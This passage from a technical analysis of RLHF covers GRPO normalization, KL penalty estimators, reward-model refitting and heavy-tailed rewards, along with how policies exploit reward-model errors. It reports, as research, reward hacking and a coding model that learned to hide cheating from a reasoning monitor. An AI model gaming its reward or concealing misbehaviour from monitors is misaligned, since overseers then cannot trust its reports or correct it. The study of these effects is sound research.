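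The division also removes the protection that small steps give when two actions have nearly equal rewards. In the earlier example with a proximal penalty of 10, a lead of 0.001 took 100,000 steps to make A almost certain. If the division scales that lead up to 1, A becomes almost certain in only about 100 steps.

### Which prompts and errors the division amplifies

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives that, when answers are simply right or wrong and groups are large, GRPO maximizes 2 arcsin √p rather than the success rate p. A one-point improvement then counts about five times as much on a prompt with a 1% success rate as on one with a 50% success rate.

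This difficulty bias reduces the extra weight on evenly contested prompts but does not eliminate it, so *What Broke & Why* overstates the effect when it describes those prompts as nearly ignored. Without division by the standard deviation, the absolute advantages in a group of eight answers add up to 4 when four are right and 1.75 when seven are, a ratio of 2.3. With the division, the totals are 8 and 5.3, a ratio of 1.5.

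The effect is more serious with learned rewards, whose small differences may be mostly error. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models each reward as a true value plus noise and finds that the division is harmful when rewards are noisy and close together. In its experiment with a Bradley-Terry reward model, removing the division improved both the quality and the diversity of responses. Removing it made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the noise in GRPO's gradient has a lower bound inversely proportional to the variance of a prompt's rewards.

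These experiments measured performance, not how the policy responds when the reward model is refit, but problems with the two are likely to occur together. When a reward model scores all responses almost equally, small errors can determine their ranking, and refitting the model can easily reverse it.

### Training without the division

Several methods omit the division. *Dr. GRPO*, short for "GRPO done right", only subtracts the group mean, and it also corrects a bias that favours long wrong answers. Qi and colleagues also compute advantages without the division, as does *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. In one of that paper's settings, the division's predicted effect was to shift the policy at which training settles by up to 0.19, and trained 9-billion-parameter models ended up within 0.01 of the predicted values.

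With a fixed KL penalty, omitting the division restores the sensitivity constant at the point where the expected gradient is zero. Subtracting the mean reward of a group of G responses scales the expected reward gradient by 1 − 1/G, because the mean includes each response's own reward. The constant is therefore (1 − 1/G)/(2β), which is 4.7 instead of 5 at β = 0.1 and G = 16. Without a KL penalty, omitting the division still makes the policy respond more slowly to near-ties, but no single constant holds for every length of training.

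Omitting the division also makes the penalty stronger relative to the advantages at the same β. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that when only one response in the group is right, omitting it shrinks the advantages by a factor of nearly 3 for groups of 8 and up to about 10 for groups of 64 to 128. Comparing training with and without the division at a fixed β therefore changes both the relative weight of prompts and the overall strength of the penalty.

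*REINFORCE++* (2025) proves that GRPO's normalized advantage is biased for any finite group, and normalizes advantages across the whole batch instead. A small reward gap on one prompt then stays small relative to the gaps on other prompts. But if refitting halves the reward gaps on every prompt, the batch's standard deviation also halves, so the advantages stay the same and the effective penalty strength falls by half.

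## From the exact optimum to the policy that training produces

With a fixed KL penalty and no reward rescaling, the exact optimum moves by at most Δ/(2β) when the reward changes. Training only approximates that optimum, because it stops after a limited number of steps, works from samples, and often follows the gradient of a different objective. A trained policy can therefore score almost as well as the optimum and still be far from it, and two runs on the same reward can produce different policies.

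### How far a near-optimal policy can be from the optimum

The derivation of the optimal policy π\* showed that J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*), with a maximum of β ln Z. Subtracting gives

J(π\*) − J(π) = β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The left side is the policy's shortfall, g. For example, suppose responses A and B have rewards of 1 and 0, the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and β = 0.1. A policy that chooses A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2 has an objective of 0.781, and the optimum has 0.931. The shortfall is 0.150, which equals β times the policy's divergence from the optimum, 1.50 nats.

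For discounted sequential decisions, Chen and colleagues prove that the shortfall is β/(1 − γ) times the KL divergence at each state, averaged over the states that the trained policy visits. A small shortfall therefore hardly constrains the policy in states it rarely reaches.

Now suppose that two runs train on rewards that differ by at most Δ, and each ends with a shortfall of at most g.

1. By Pinsker's inequality, each trained policy lies within √(g/(2β)) of its own optimum in total variation.
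2. The two optima lie within Δ/(2β) of each other.
3. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the two trained policies is at most

Δ/(2β) + 2√(g/(2β))

The second term does not shrink when Δ does. Suppose A and B have equal rewards, the reference is even and β = 0.1. The optimum is an even split, but a policy that gives A a probability of 0.72 falls short of the maximum objective by only 0.01, and so does one that gives A 0.28. These two policies are 0.44 apart, just under the bound of 0.45, although the reward has not changed. At β = 0.01, always choosing A and always choosing B each fall short by only 0.007, so two policies can be 1 apart. All these policies earn the same expected reward, so a plot of reward during training would not show the difference.

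| Penalty strength β | Second term when g = 0.01 | Shortfall needed to bring the second term down to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.0005 |
| 0.01 | 1.41 (uninformative) | 0.00005 |
| 0.001 | 4.47 (uninformative) | 0.000005 |

A small shortfall is sufficient for a policy to inherit the optimum's smoothness, but it isn't necessary, so a large shortfall does not prove that a policy is oversensitive. For example, if training never moved the policy from the reference, the shortfall could be large, but the policy would not respond to the reward at all.

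Developers also cannot easily measure g, because β ln Z depends on the average of exp(r/β) under the reference. At β = 0.001, a response with a reward of 1 counts e¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much as one with a reward of 0, so responses too rare to appear in any sample can dominate the average. Developers can more easily do a partial check by comparing r(y) − β ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] across sampled responses, since it has the same value for every response at the optimum. For the 0.8/0.2 policy above, it is 0.95 for A and 0.09 for B, so training has not reached the optimum. Equal values on the sampled responses would be encouraging but would not show that the other responses have the same value.

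### When gradient training provably reaches the optimum

If training drives g to zero, the second term disappears. Chen and colleagues prove that this happens exponentially fast under idealized conditions, for a discounted problem with a KL penalty toward a fixed reference at every step. The objective is not concave in the policy's parameters, so they have to rule out gradient training stalling at a poor policy. They do this in two stages.

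1. The shortfall is at most C times the squared length of the gradient, so training can stall only where the shortfall is zero. C becomes very large when the policy is almost deterministic, because changing the parameters then barely changes the probabilities.
2. The KL penalty grows without limit as the parameters grow, while the rewards are bounded and training never worsens the objective. The parameters therefore stay in a bounded region, where C has a finite maximum.

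The theorem assumes exact gradients and infinitesimally small steps. It also assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability is linear in the parameters, apart from normalization, and that the features can represent the action values of every policy. Finally, for any direction in feature space, the actions tied for the highest score must together have zero probability under the reference. A finite set of actions violates this last assumption if the reference gives each action some probability, so the theorem does not cover a vocabulary of tokens. Some natural features violate it even with continuous actions. In an example from Chen and colleagues that uses piecewise linear "hat" functions, the penalty levels off at ln 3, or 1.10 nats, however large the parameters become.

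For finite sets of actions, Chen and colleagues credit Mei and colleagues with a similar theorem from 2020, which assumes a separate parameter for every action in every state. A language model lies between the two cases because it chooses from a finite vocabulary, but its choices share the parameters of a deep network. The gradient may vanish at a policy that is not optimal, the network may be unable to represent the optimum, and training uses noisy gradients and finite steps.

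The guaranteed speed of convergence also falls quickly as the penalty weakens. C contains a factor that, for a one-step problem with rewards between −1 and 1, is at least exp(2/β), which is about 7.4 at β = 1 and 485 million at β = 0.1. With γ = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the factor is at least e²⁰⁰, or about 10⁸⁷. The theorem still guarantees convergence, but not within any practical time.

These are worst-case figures, but some of the slowness is real. With two responses, an even reference and A's log-odds as the only parameter, the exact gradient of the objective is

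p(1 − p) × (reward gap − β × log-odds)

where p is A's probability. At β = 0.1, a policy that has converged on a response with a lead of 1 has a p(1 − p) of about 1/22,000. If refitting then reverses the lead, gradient training with a small, fixed learning rate needs about 750 times as many steps to give B a probability of 0.9 as it would from an even split.

When each round of refitting continues from the previous policy, the same reward can therefore produce different policies, depending on the starting policy. The proximal steps described earlier avoid this slowdown because they act on log-probabilities directly, without the factor p(1 − p).

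### What early stopping does

Stopping training early can leave a policy less sensitive than the optimum. In the earlier example with a proximal penalty of λ = 10 and a fixed penalty of β = 0.0001, the sensitivity constant after 1,000 steps was about 50, compared with 5,000 for the optimum. If training starts from an even split and A's reward leads by 0.001, the shortfall after 1,000 steps is only 0.0004, but the total variation distance between the policy and the optimum is 0.475.

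Developers could rely on this protection only if they held the amount of training fixed across rounds of refitting. A rule that stops training when a validation score peaks lets that amount vary.

### Penalties with the wrong gradient

A language model has far too many possible responses to compute the KL divergence exactly, so training estimates it from samples. Let w = π_ref(y)/π(y) for a sampled response y. Three estimators are common:

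- K1 = −ln w
- K2 = ½(ln w)²
- K3 = w − 1 − ln w

The averages of K1 and K3 over responses from the current policy equal the KL divergence, while the average of K2 differs slightly from it. K3 is popular because it is never negative and usually varies less than K1.

An accurate estimate of the divergence can still give an inaccurate gradient. Changing the parameters changes both the estimate for each response and how often the policy produces that response. Developers count only the first effect if they add the estimate to the loss and differentiate it, and only the second if they subtract it from the reward.

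*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested K1 and K3 in both positions by training the language models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. The table shows the results alongside a calculation for the 0.8/0.2 policy with an even reference. A positive gradient means that training moves A's probability back toward the reference.

| Estimator and position | Expected gradient of the penalty | Training result in Shah and colleagues |
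|---|---|---|
| Exact KL divergence | 0.222 | (not computable) |
| K1 in the reward | 0.222 | Stable |
| K2 in the loss | 0.222 | (not tested) |
| K3 in the loss | 0.300 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable |
| K3 in the reward | −0.078 | Collapse |

With K1 in the loss, the expected gradient is zero for every policy, so the term adds noise but no penalty, and setting β to 0.1 doesn't give the policy a sensitivity constant. K3 in the reward is worse, because in this example it pushes the policy away from the reference. Response B is already less likely than under the reference, so its K3 is large, and subtracting K3 from B's reward makes B even less likely. Shah and colleagues saw partial or complete collapse with K3 in the reward at every β they tried, from 0.05 to 1.

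K3 in the loss matters most in practice because GRPO uses it. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that its expected gradient is the gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π). In the paper's small simulation, training with K3 in the loss converged to the optimum for the reversed penalty rather than the intended one.

As in the earlier example, sensitivity under the reversed penalty depends on the reference. If two responses tie for the highest reward, each with a small reference probability q, and the policy splits almost all its probability between them, the constant for small changes is about 1/(4βq). With β = 0.001 and q = 0.001, that is 250,000, compared with 500 for the intended penalty.

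This result holds for a single choice. In text generation, developers usually apply the estimator token by token, to texts sampled from the trained policy. Tang and Munos point out that this does not give the gradient of any standard divergence between distributions of whole texts, because it ignores how each token affects the penalties on later ones. Using K2 in the loss also ignores this effect.

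Data from older policies add further bias. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) also reports that K2 gives the right gradient when the samples come from the current policy, but finds that K2 is biased too when they come from an older one, though generally less than K1 or K3. Shah and colleagues note that all four of their settings are biased with such samples. The bias affects any method that takes several gradient steps on each batch.

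A biased penalty can still restrain the policy. When Shah and colleagues trained on data from outdated policies, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both stabilized runs that were unstable without a penalty. With samples from the current policy and β = 0.05, Qwen2.5-7B scored higher with the unbiased penalty, K1 in the reward, than with the biased one, K3 in the loss. The average relative improvement was 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on science tests. The reward was a fixed check of the final answer, so these results concern performance and stability during training, not the response to a new reward.

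Sampling noise remains even when the gradients are correct. In Tang and Munos's simulation, the policy's divergence from the optimum stopped falling at a level that was lower when each update used more samples. A weaker penalty should let noise move the policy further from the optimum, because the pull back toward it is proportional to β. For a given learning rate and amount of noise, weakening the penalty leaves the typical shortfall about the same but spreads the policies out in proportion to 1/√β. The second term of the bound grows at the same rate.

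### The perturbation experiments in *The Policy Cliff*

Xu changed a reward slightly and retrained a large model. The starting point was a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, a 72-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. Training used three classes of prompts (safety, human values and general), each with its own reward model. Xu compared three runs:

- Model-1 was the baseline.
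- Model-2 used the same data and mixture, but a slightly modified safety reward model.
- Model-3 used Model-1's reward models, but without about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal.

Both changes shifted scores on safety and human-value benchmarks that differed from the training data. Xu calls the shifts between Model-1 and Model-2 significant and widespread, and the difference between Model-1 and Model-3 large. The paper shows these results in a chart but doesn't state their size. Xu takes them as strong evidence that the map from rewards to policies is brittle.

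The appendix lists a KL coefficient of 0.001, with K3 in the loss, and one pass over the data. It does not give the size of the change in the safety reward or mention repeated seeds. Without repeats, the shifts could come from the reward, chance or both. Xu acknowledges that sampling noise causes differences between runs and that the theory lacks systematic empirical validation. Xu also found comparable training curves and final performance with a second software framework. This suggests that chance differences were not enormous, but the comparison includes no figures, so it cannot show that they were smaller than the reported shifts.

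A shift well beyond chance would still not demonstrate a jump. If a benchmark scores each answer from 0 to 1, a change of 5 percentage points requires an average total variation distance of at least 0.05 on its prompts. At β = 0.001, the exact optimum can move that far when Δ is only 0.0001, even though it is Lipschitz. Even the constant of 500 does not apply to Xu's runs, because they normalized rewards within groups and used K3 in the loss. The listed settings include no entropy bonus, the remedy that Xu's theorem supports. The experiment therefore examined a weakly regularized system. Its result fits the theory, but it did not test whether stronger regularization would have reduced the shifts.

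The comparison with Model-3 is different because no reward changed. If a policy could adjust its answer to each prompt separately, removing 200 prompts would not change the optimum on the others. Any effect on the benchmarks must therefore come from parameters shared between prompts or from differences in how training unfolded, and the bound Δ/(2β) doesn't cover either of these.

Xu also reinterprets other researchers' experiments, and these reinterpretations have similar limits. In one experiment, developers penalized a coding model when a monitor detected cheating in its written reasoning, and the model learned to cheat without revealing it in that reasoning. Xu interprets this as an abrupt shift between strategies but notes that the size of the reward change is unknown. In another, removing one dataset from a mixture caused large changes in performance, which Xu calls suggestive evidence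 rather than strict proof.

### Separating the reward from the seed

The random seed sets things like the order of the data and the initial values of new parameters. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) treats a change of seed as the control condition for any comparison of training methods, because it shows how much results vary when nothing else changes. In its experiments, the variance between training runs was about twice the error bar researchers usually quote.

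Other studies find differences large enough to matter for a comparison like Xu's. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports fine-tuning models five times on the same data with the same settings. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score of a Llama model with about a billion parameters was 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) also compares five seeds, on standard language-understanding tasks. The standard deviation of accuracy reached 4.3 percentage points on one task (a variance of 18.2).

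Changing the order of the data is enough to produce most of this variation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) gives results for small language models trained from scratch, with five runs per condition. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both the initial parameters and the data order varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Removing 200 prompts can also change which prompts appear together in later batches, so Model-3 might have differed from Model-1 even if those prompts had no special importance.

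These seed comparisons did not vary the reward, and most concern supervised training, so their figures may not carry over to reinforcement learning. They still help estimate how many runs a convincing test might need. If the standard deviation between seeds were 4.3 points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 6 points, so a 5-point shift could easily arise by chance. With six seeds for each reward model, the same shift would be about two standard errors. Using the same seed for both reward models would not solve the problem, because once the two policies sample one different token, later batches diverge too.

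A direct test of the second premise would repeat this for several values of β and for reward changes of several sizes, measured on the responses the policies produce. The distance between policies trained on the same reward would estimate the part that remains when Δ is zero. The rate at which the distance grows with Δ would estimate the sensitivity, which could be compared with 1/(2β).

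## Reward changes that are small on the data and large elsewhere

Every bound so far measures a refit by Δ, the largest change in the reward of any response. Developers never observe Δ. They fit a reward model to comparisons between responses that some policy produced, so the fit limits the average error on such responses but only loosely constrains the rewards of other responses. A good fit therefore does not imply the third premise, that refitting changes the reward only a little on every response the policy can produce.

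### What the data leave open

Suppose the comparisons come from the reference policy, and the size of a refit is the root-mean-square change in reward under that policy (the square root of the average squared change). Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* that when each response has its own separate reward, the squared change at one response can be as large as the average squared change divided by that response's probability. If the root-mean-square change is 0.01, the reward of a response with probability 0.5 can have changed by at most 0.014, but that of a one-in-a-million response by as much as 10. Real reward models share features between responses, which limits how much a rare response's reward can change when it resembles common responses.

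*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how this affects the policy. The reference policy gives a safe response a probability of 1/2 and two rare responses 1/(2n) each, where n is the number of comparisons. Two candidate reward models give the safe response a reward of 0.5. The first model gives one rare response 1 and the other 0, the second does the reverse, and both give every other response 0. About 14% of the time, none of the n comparisons includes either rare response, so the two models fit the data equally well.

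A refit could therefore replace one model with the other without any reason in the data. With n = 10,000, the switch moves 1.5% of the KL-regularized optimum's probability at β = 0.1, 50% at β = 0.054, and 96% at β = 0.04. The bound still holds, but only because Δ is 1. Half the probability moves at β = 1/(2 ln n), so even a million comparisons, with the rare responses correspondingly rarer, would lower that β only to 0.036.

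Reward models trained on the same data can differ little on that data and much more elsewhere. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, combining five pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds. On a summarization task, the 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of the same 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. Agreement fell further as reinforcement learning moved the policy away from its starting point, especially under a weak KL penalty.

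Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more, which applies to Wolf and colleagues' loop because every refit starts from the same checkpoint. Changing the underlying model between refits would be riskier. *RewardBench 2* (2025) finds that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model, whatever preference data they were trained on.

Reward models can disagree even when they share a checkpoint. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models shared a frozen language model and differed only in the final layer that produces the score. Their scores for the same response had variances of 3 to 14. Some of that spread may be harmless, since adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt does not change the optimal policy.

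### The price of a rare exploit

Let one response have reference probability q and a reward that exceeds every other response's by a. As in the single-token example, a KL penalty multiplies its reference odds, q/(1 − q), by exp(a/β), so the odds are even when

a = β ln[(1 − q)/q] ≈ β ln(1/q)

For a one-in-a-million response, ln(1/q) is 13.8, so the response needs an advantage of 13.8β, which is 1.38 at β = 0.1 and 0.14 at β = 0.01. Always giving a rare exploit adds ln(1/q) nats of KL divergence, and each nat lowers the objective by β. The exploit therefore raises the objective once the error in its reward exceeds β ln(1/q).

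The policy changes quickly around that threshold. At β = 0.01, raising the rare response's reward by 0.10 relative to the others brings its probability to only 2%, but a raise of 0.14 brings the probability to 55%, and a raise of 0.18 brings it to 98.5%. The last refit changes the reward by a root-mean-square of 0.00018 under the reference policy, so it would look negligible on the data. The privacy lemma's allowance for responses that stay rare covers only changes well below the threshold.

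The KL penalty for adopting an exploit depends on q, the total probability that the reference policy assigns to all responses sharing it. Eisenstein and colleagues observed a chat model that overused formulaic answer formats. If the reference policy uses such a format 1% of the time, switching to it entirely incurs a penalty of only 4.6β, but the data will contain many examples of it and can correct the reward. Rarer exploits incur a larger penalty, but the data constrain their rewards less. The penalty grows as ln(1/q), while the largest error consistent with a given root-mean-square error grows faster, as 1/√q. With a root-mean-square error of 0.01 and β = 0.1, the possible error exceeds the penalty when q falls below roughly one in 10,000.

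### When no optimum exists

A reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx). Z, the average of exp(r/β) in the closed form, is then infinite for every β. The regularized objective has no maximum, so there is no optimal policy and the smoothness theorem does not apply.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can then earn an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. The proof constructs a policy that raises the probability of rewards above a threshold t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average reward, however large t is, while the divergence shrinks to zero as t grows.

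Suppose, for example, that the probability of a reward above x is 1/x³ for every x above 1. Raising the probability of rewards above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds 15 to the average reward and 0.15 nats to the KL divergence. Raising the probability of rewards above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵ also adds 15 to the average reward, but only 0.0003 nats to the KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models, where the reward depends only on the finished text.

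If the learned reward is the true utility plus a heavy-tailed error, such a policy can achieve arbitrarily high learned reward while being no more useful than the reference policy. The paper calls this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

With light tails, a small divergence allows only a small gain in reward. Kwa and colleagues also state that if the error and the utility are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, average utility grows without limit as β approaches zero. Strictly, this requires tails lighter than every exponential. If the probability of a reward above x is e^(−x), Z is finite only for β above 1, so a weaker penalty again has no optimum.

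Independence is the more doubtful assumption, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors seem to violate it. They give a counterexample in which utility V follows a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so it averages zero at every level of utility. Very high rewards then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large errors. They give the average utility of such responses as 0 in the limit, but the correct limit is 1, because selection still favours the best of the mediocre responses. Average utility still stays bounded while the reward does not. Under the KL-regularized optimum, average utility also approaches 1 as β shrinks.

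A real language model has finitely many responses up to a given length, each with a finite score, so Z is always finite and the bound Δ/(2β) still holds. But a few enormous scores can make Δ enormous too, so in practice they have much the same effect as a heavy tail.

### How heavy the tails are

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked approximately normally distributed in most cases, although Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

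They also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored about 2.6 above the chat model's average, but its log-probability under the chat model was −1,340. Producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only 0.026. If every other text earned the average reward, this sequence would reach a probability of one half only when β fell to about 2.6/1,340, or 0.0019. That is a very weak penalty, but it is stronger than the 0.0001 that Wolf and colleagues used.

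These measurements make infinite averages unlikely for such models, but they give little information about the exploits that matter at ordinary penalty strengths. A sample of 16,000 will usually miss anything rarer than one in 16,000, where the KL penalty is 9.7β. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and it looked for high scores without checking whether the sequences were also reasonably likely.

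In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also report that common open reward models appear roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. But when they trained a policy to attack a reward model under a KL penalty, the policy's rewards became heavy-tailed. A reward distribution that looks safe under the reference policy can therefore have extremes that appear only under optimization.

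### Bounded rewards

Clipping the reward to a range from 0 to R guarantees that an optimum exists at every β and that no response becomes more than exp(R/β) times as likely as under the reference. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, so a one-in-a-million response can reach a probability of at most about 2%. At β = 0.01, the factor is exp(100), which is too large to limit that response's probability.

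This cap leads to a sensitivity constant for the average change in reward, in place of the largest. By the covariance formula, total variation grows at a rate of at most σ/(2β), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward changes under the current policy. Since no response is more than exp(R/β) times as likely as under the reference, σ is at most exp(R/(2β)) times the root-mean-square change there. Therefore

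total variation distance ≤ exp(R/(2β))/(2β) × root-mean-square change under the reference

For R = 1, the constant is 0.82 at β = 1 and 742 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01 it is about 3 × 10²³, which is too large to guarantee anything. Clipping therefore works only when the penalty is strong relative to the range of rewards.

Clipping gives every response above the cap the same reward, so the policy can't learn which of them are better. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses if its reward were clipped. Clipping discards less useful information when the reward is learned and its extremes are mostly error.

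### Pessimism where data are thin

Developers can subtract an allowance for uncertainty from the estimated reward, as in the privacy work on RLHF, instead of capping every reward. Zhao and colleagues choose the allowance so that, with high probability, the result never exceeds the true reward. When every response has its own reward, the allowance is proportional to 1/√q, where q is the probability that the reference gives that response. The allowance is therefore 1,000 times as large for a one-in-a-million response as for one that the reference always gives.

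Their proof gives a useful bound on the policy. Move the reward gradually from its true values to the pessimistic estimates. The most underestimated responses lose probability fastest, so the average squared error under the policy can only fall along the way. Combining this with the covariance formula gives

total variation distance from the true optimum ≤ (root-mean-square error under the true optimum)/(2β)

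Pessimism therefore restores the original constant, 1/(2β), with an average error in place of Δ. If β = 0.1 and two successive refits each have an average error of 0.01, each policy is within 0.05 of the same target, so the two policies are within 0.1 of each other.

The error in this bound includes the allowance itself. If the best responses are rare in the data, pessimism lowers their rewards too, and the policy avoids them. Zhao and colleagues prove that this is partly unavoidable with a KL penalty. In the worst case, the number of samples any method needs grows in proportion to the largest ratio of a response's probability under the optimal policy to its probability under the reference policy.

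For neural networks, nobody can compute the right allowance for uncertainty exactly. A common substitute is to train an ensemble of reward models and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Eisenstein and colleagues combined five models, in one version by using the mean score minus the standard deviation. The ensembles were more robust than single models, particularly when their members had different pretraining seeds, but pretraining each member separately takes a lot of compute.

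Using five reward models did not eliminate the exploits, because all five sometimes made the same mistake. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that averaging n reward models brings the trained policy's true reward toward the ideal at a rate of 1/√n, but this can hold only for errors that the models do not share. Averaging five models would reduce the independent part of a refit's change by a factor of 2.2 and leave the shared part unchanged.

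### Chi-squared penalties

The third remedy changes the penalty itself. A chi-squared penalty replaces the KL divergence with

D(π) = ½ Σ π_ref(y) [π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1]²

The optimal policy is then π_ref(y) × max(0, 1 + (r(y) − c)/β), where c makes the probabilities sum to 1. A response's probability grows linearly rather than exponentially with its reward, so a rare exploit needs a much larger reward advantage to become likely. The table gives the advantage a response needs to reach even odds at β = 0.1.

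| Reference probability | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 5.0 |
| 0.001 | 0.69 | 50 |
| 0.000001 | 1.38 | 50,000 |

The penalty's curvature in the direction of each response is β/π_ref(y), which is greatest for the rarest responses. Zhao and colleagues use this property to show that the policy's shortfall depends only on the average squared reward error under the reference. The strong-convexity argument for the KL penalty carries over in the same way:

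1. Let v be the change in the optimal policy when the reward changes by δ. Strong convexity gives β Σ v(y)²/π_ref(y) ≤ Σ v(y) δ(y).
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right side is at most √(Σ v(y)²/π_ref(y)) times the root-mean-square change under the reference. Hence √(Σ v(y)²/π_ref(y)) is at most that change divided by β.
3. Total variation distance is half the sum of |v(y)|, which by the same inequality is at most half of √(Σ v(y)²/π_ref(y)).

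Therefore

total variation distance ≤ (root-mean-square change under the reference)/(2β)

The constant is again 1/(2β), but it now multiplies a quantity that data from the reference can control. At β = 0.01, the refit that raised a response's probability from one in a million to 98.5% would here raise it only to 19 in a million.

An optimum also exists for heavy-tailed rewards whenever the reward's standard deviation under the reference is finite, because the gain in average reward is at most √(2D) times that standard deviation. In the earlier example with tail 1/x³, raising the average reward by 15 would require a D of at least 150, but could require as little as 0.0003 nats of KL divergence.

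Zhang and colleagues prove a related bound for Rényi divergences, a family whose order-2 member is a function of the chi-squared divergence. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards, a stronger reward model's scores rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10. Because all the runs used the same coefficient and the Rényi divergence never decreases with its order, part of the benefit may come from the penalty's strength rather than its shape.

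Huang and colleagues tested a penalty that adds the chi-squared and KL divergences. They applied it to a method that trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4o judged its summaries against a baseline. With β = 0.05 and one pass over the data, the win rate was 56.5% with the combined penalty and 55.8% with KL alone, a difference within the noise. With β = 0.005 and four passes, the rates were 51.6% and 0.5%. The combined penalty made training much less sensitive to a poor choice of β but did not clearly improve the best result.

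The main drawback of a chi-squared penalty is that it restricts rare good answers just as much as rare exploits. Suppose the right answer has a reference probability of 0.001 and a reward advantage of 1, and we want the policy to give it with probability 0.9. This requires β = 0.11 with a KL penalty but β = 0.0011 with a chi-squared penalty, so the constant 1/(2β) rises from 4.6 to 450. If the reference probability is 0.1 instead, switching from KL to chi-squared only doubles the constant, from 2.2 to 4.4. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) studies a general family of penalties that includes both, so developers have other options.

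In a refitting loop, developers would also need to keep comparisons from the reference in every refit, because the new comparisons come from the current policy. The chi-squared optimum can give zero probability to responses that the reference often produces, and the rewards for those responses could otherwise drift unobserved. If comparisons from the reference made up half of the data, the root-mean-square reward change under the reference would be at most √2 times the change on the data as a whole, and the constant would rise from 0.5/β to about 0.71/β.

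## From a smooth policy to a loop that converges

Even when a policy responds smoothly to the reward, its response can be too strong for the refitting loop to converge. The fourth premise is therefore that the sensitivity constant, 1/(2β), is small enough. The loop converges only if the data's sensitivity to the reward model, ε, stays below μ/ℓ, which sets a minimum value for β.

### The minimum penalty strength

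Suppose the parameters of two reward models are a distance d apart, no response's reward differs between the models by more than Ld, and no two responses are more than a distance D apart.

1. The largest reward change, Δ, is at most Ld.
2. The two optimal policies therefore differ by at most Ld/(2β) in total variation.
3. Turning one policy's responses into the other's means moving at most that much probability over a distance of at most D. The earth mover's distance is thus at most DLd/(2β), and ε is at most DL/(2β).

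This is below μ/ℓ if

β > ℓDL/(2μ)

With L = D = 1 and ℓ/μ = 10, β must exceed 5 for rewards on a scale of 0 to 1. At β = 10, each turn of the loop at least halves the distance between two reward models, but at β = 5.5 the guaranteed reduction is only 9%. These are very strong penalties. At β = 5, a reward lead of 1 raises a response's probability only from 0.5 to 0.55. Wolf and colleagues used a penalty 50,000 times weaker than the threshold of 5.

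The threshold rises further because a comparison contains two responses from the policy. The distance between data distributions can therefore be twice as large, so β must exceed 10. Real loops also work from samples, for which a theorem by Perdomo and colleagues requires ε to be below μ/(2ℓ). This doubles the threshold again, to 20. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that the model ends up near the stable point, and the number of samples it requires grows exponentially with the dimension of the data.

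The ratio ℓ/μ = 10 may also be too low. Suppose the reward is linear in a set of features. When all the parameters are zero, the slope of the Bradley-Terry loss is half the difference between the two responses' features, so ℓ is at least 1/2. Each comparison curves the loss in only one direction, so if the comparisons leave some direction uncovered, μ can come only from a quadratic penalty on the parameters. With a penalty coefficient of 0.01, ℓ/μ is at least 50. Developers can lower the required β by raising that coefficient, but this also shrinks the fitted rewards toward zero.

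### Why a loop can settle below the threshold

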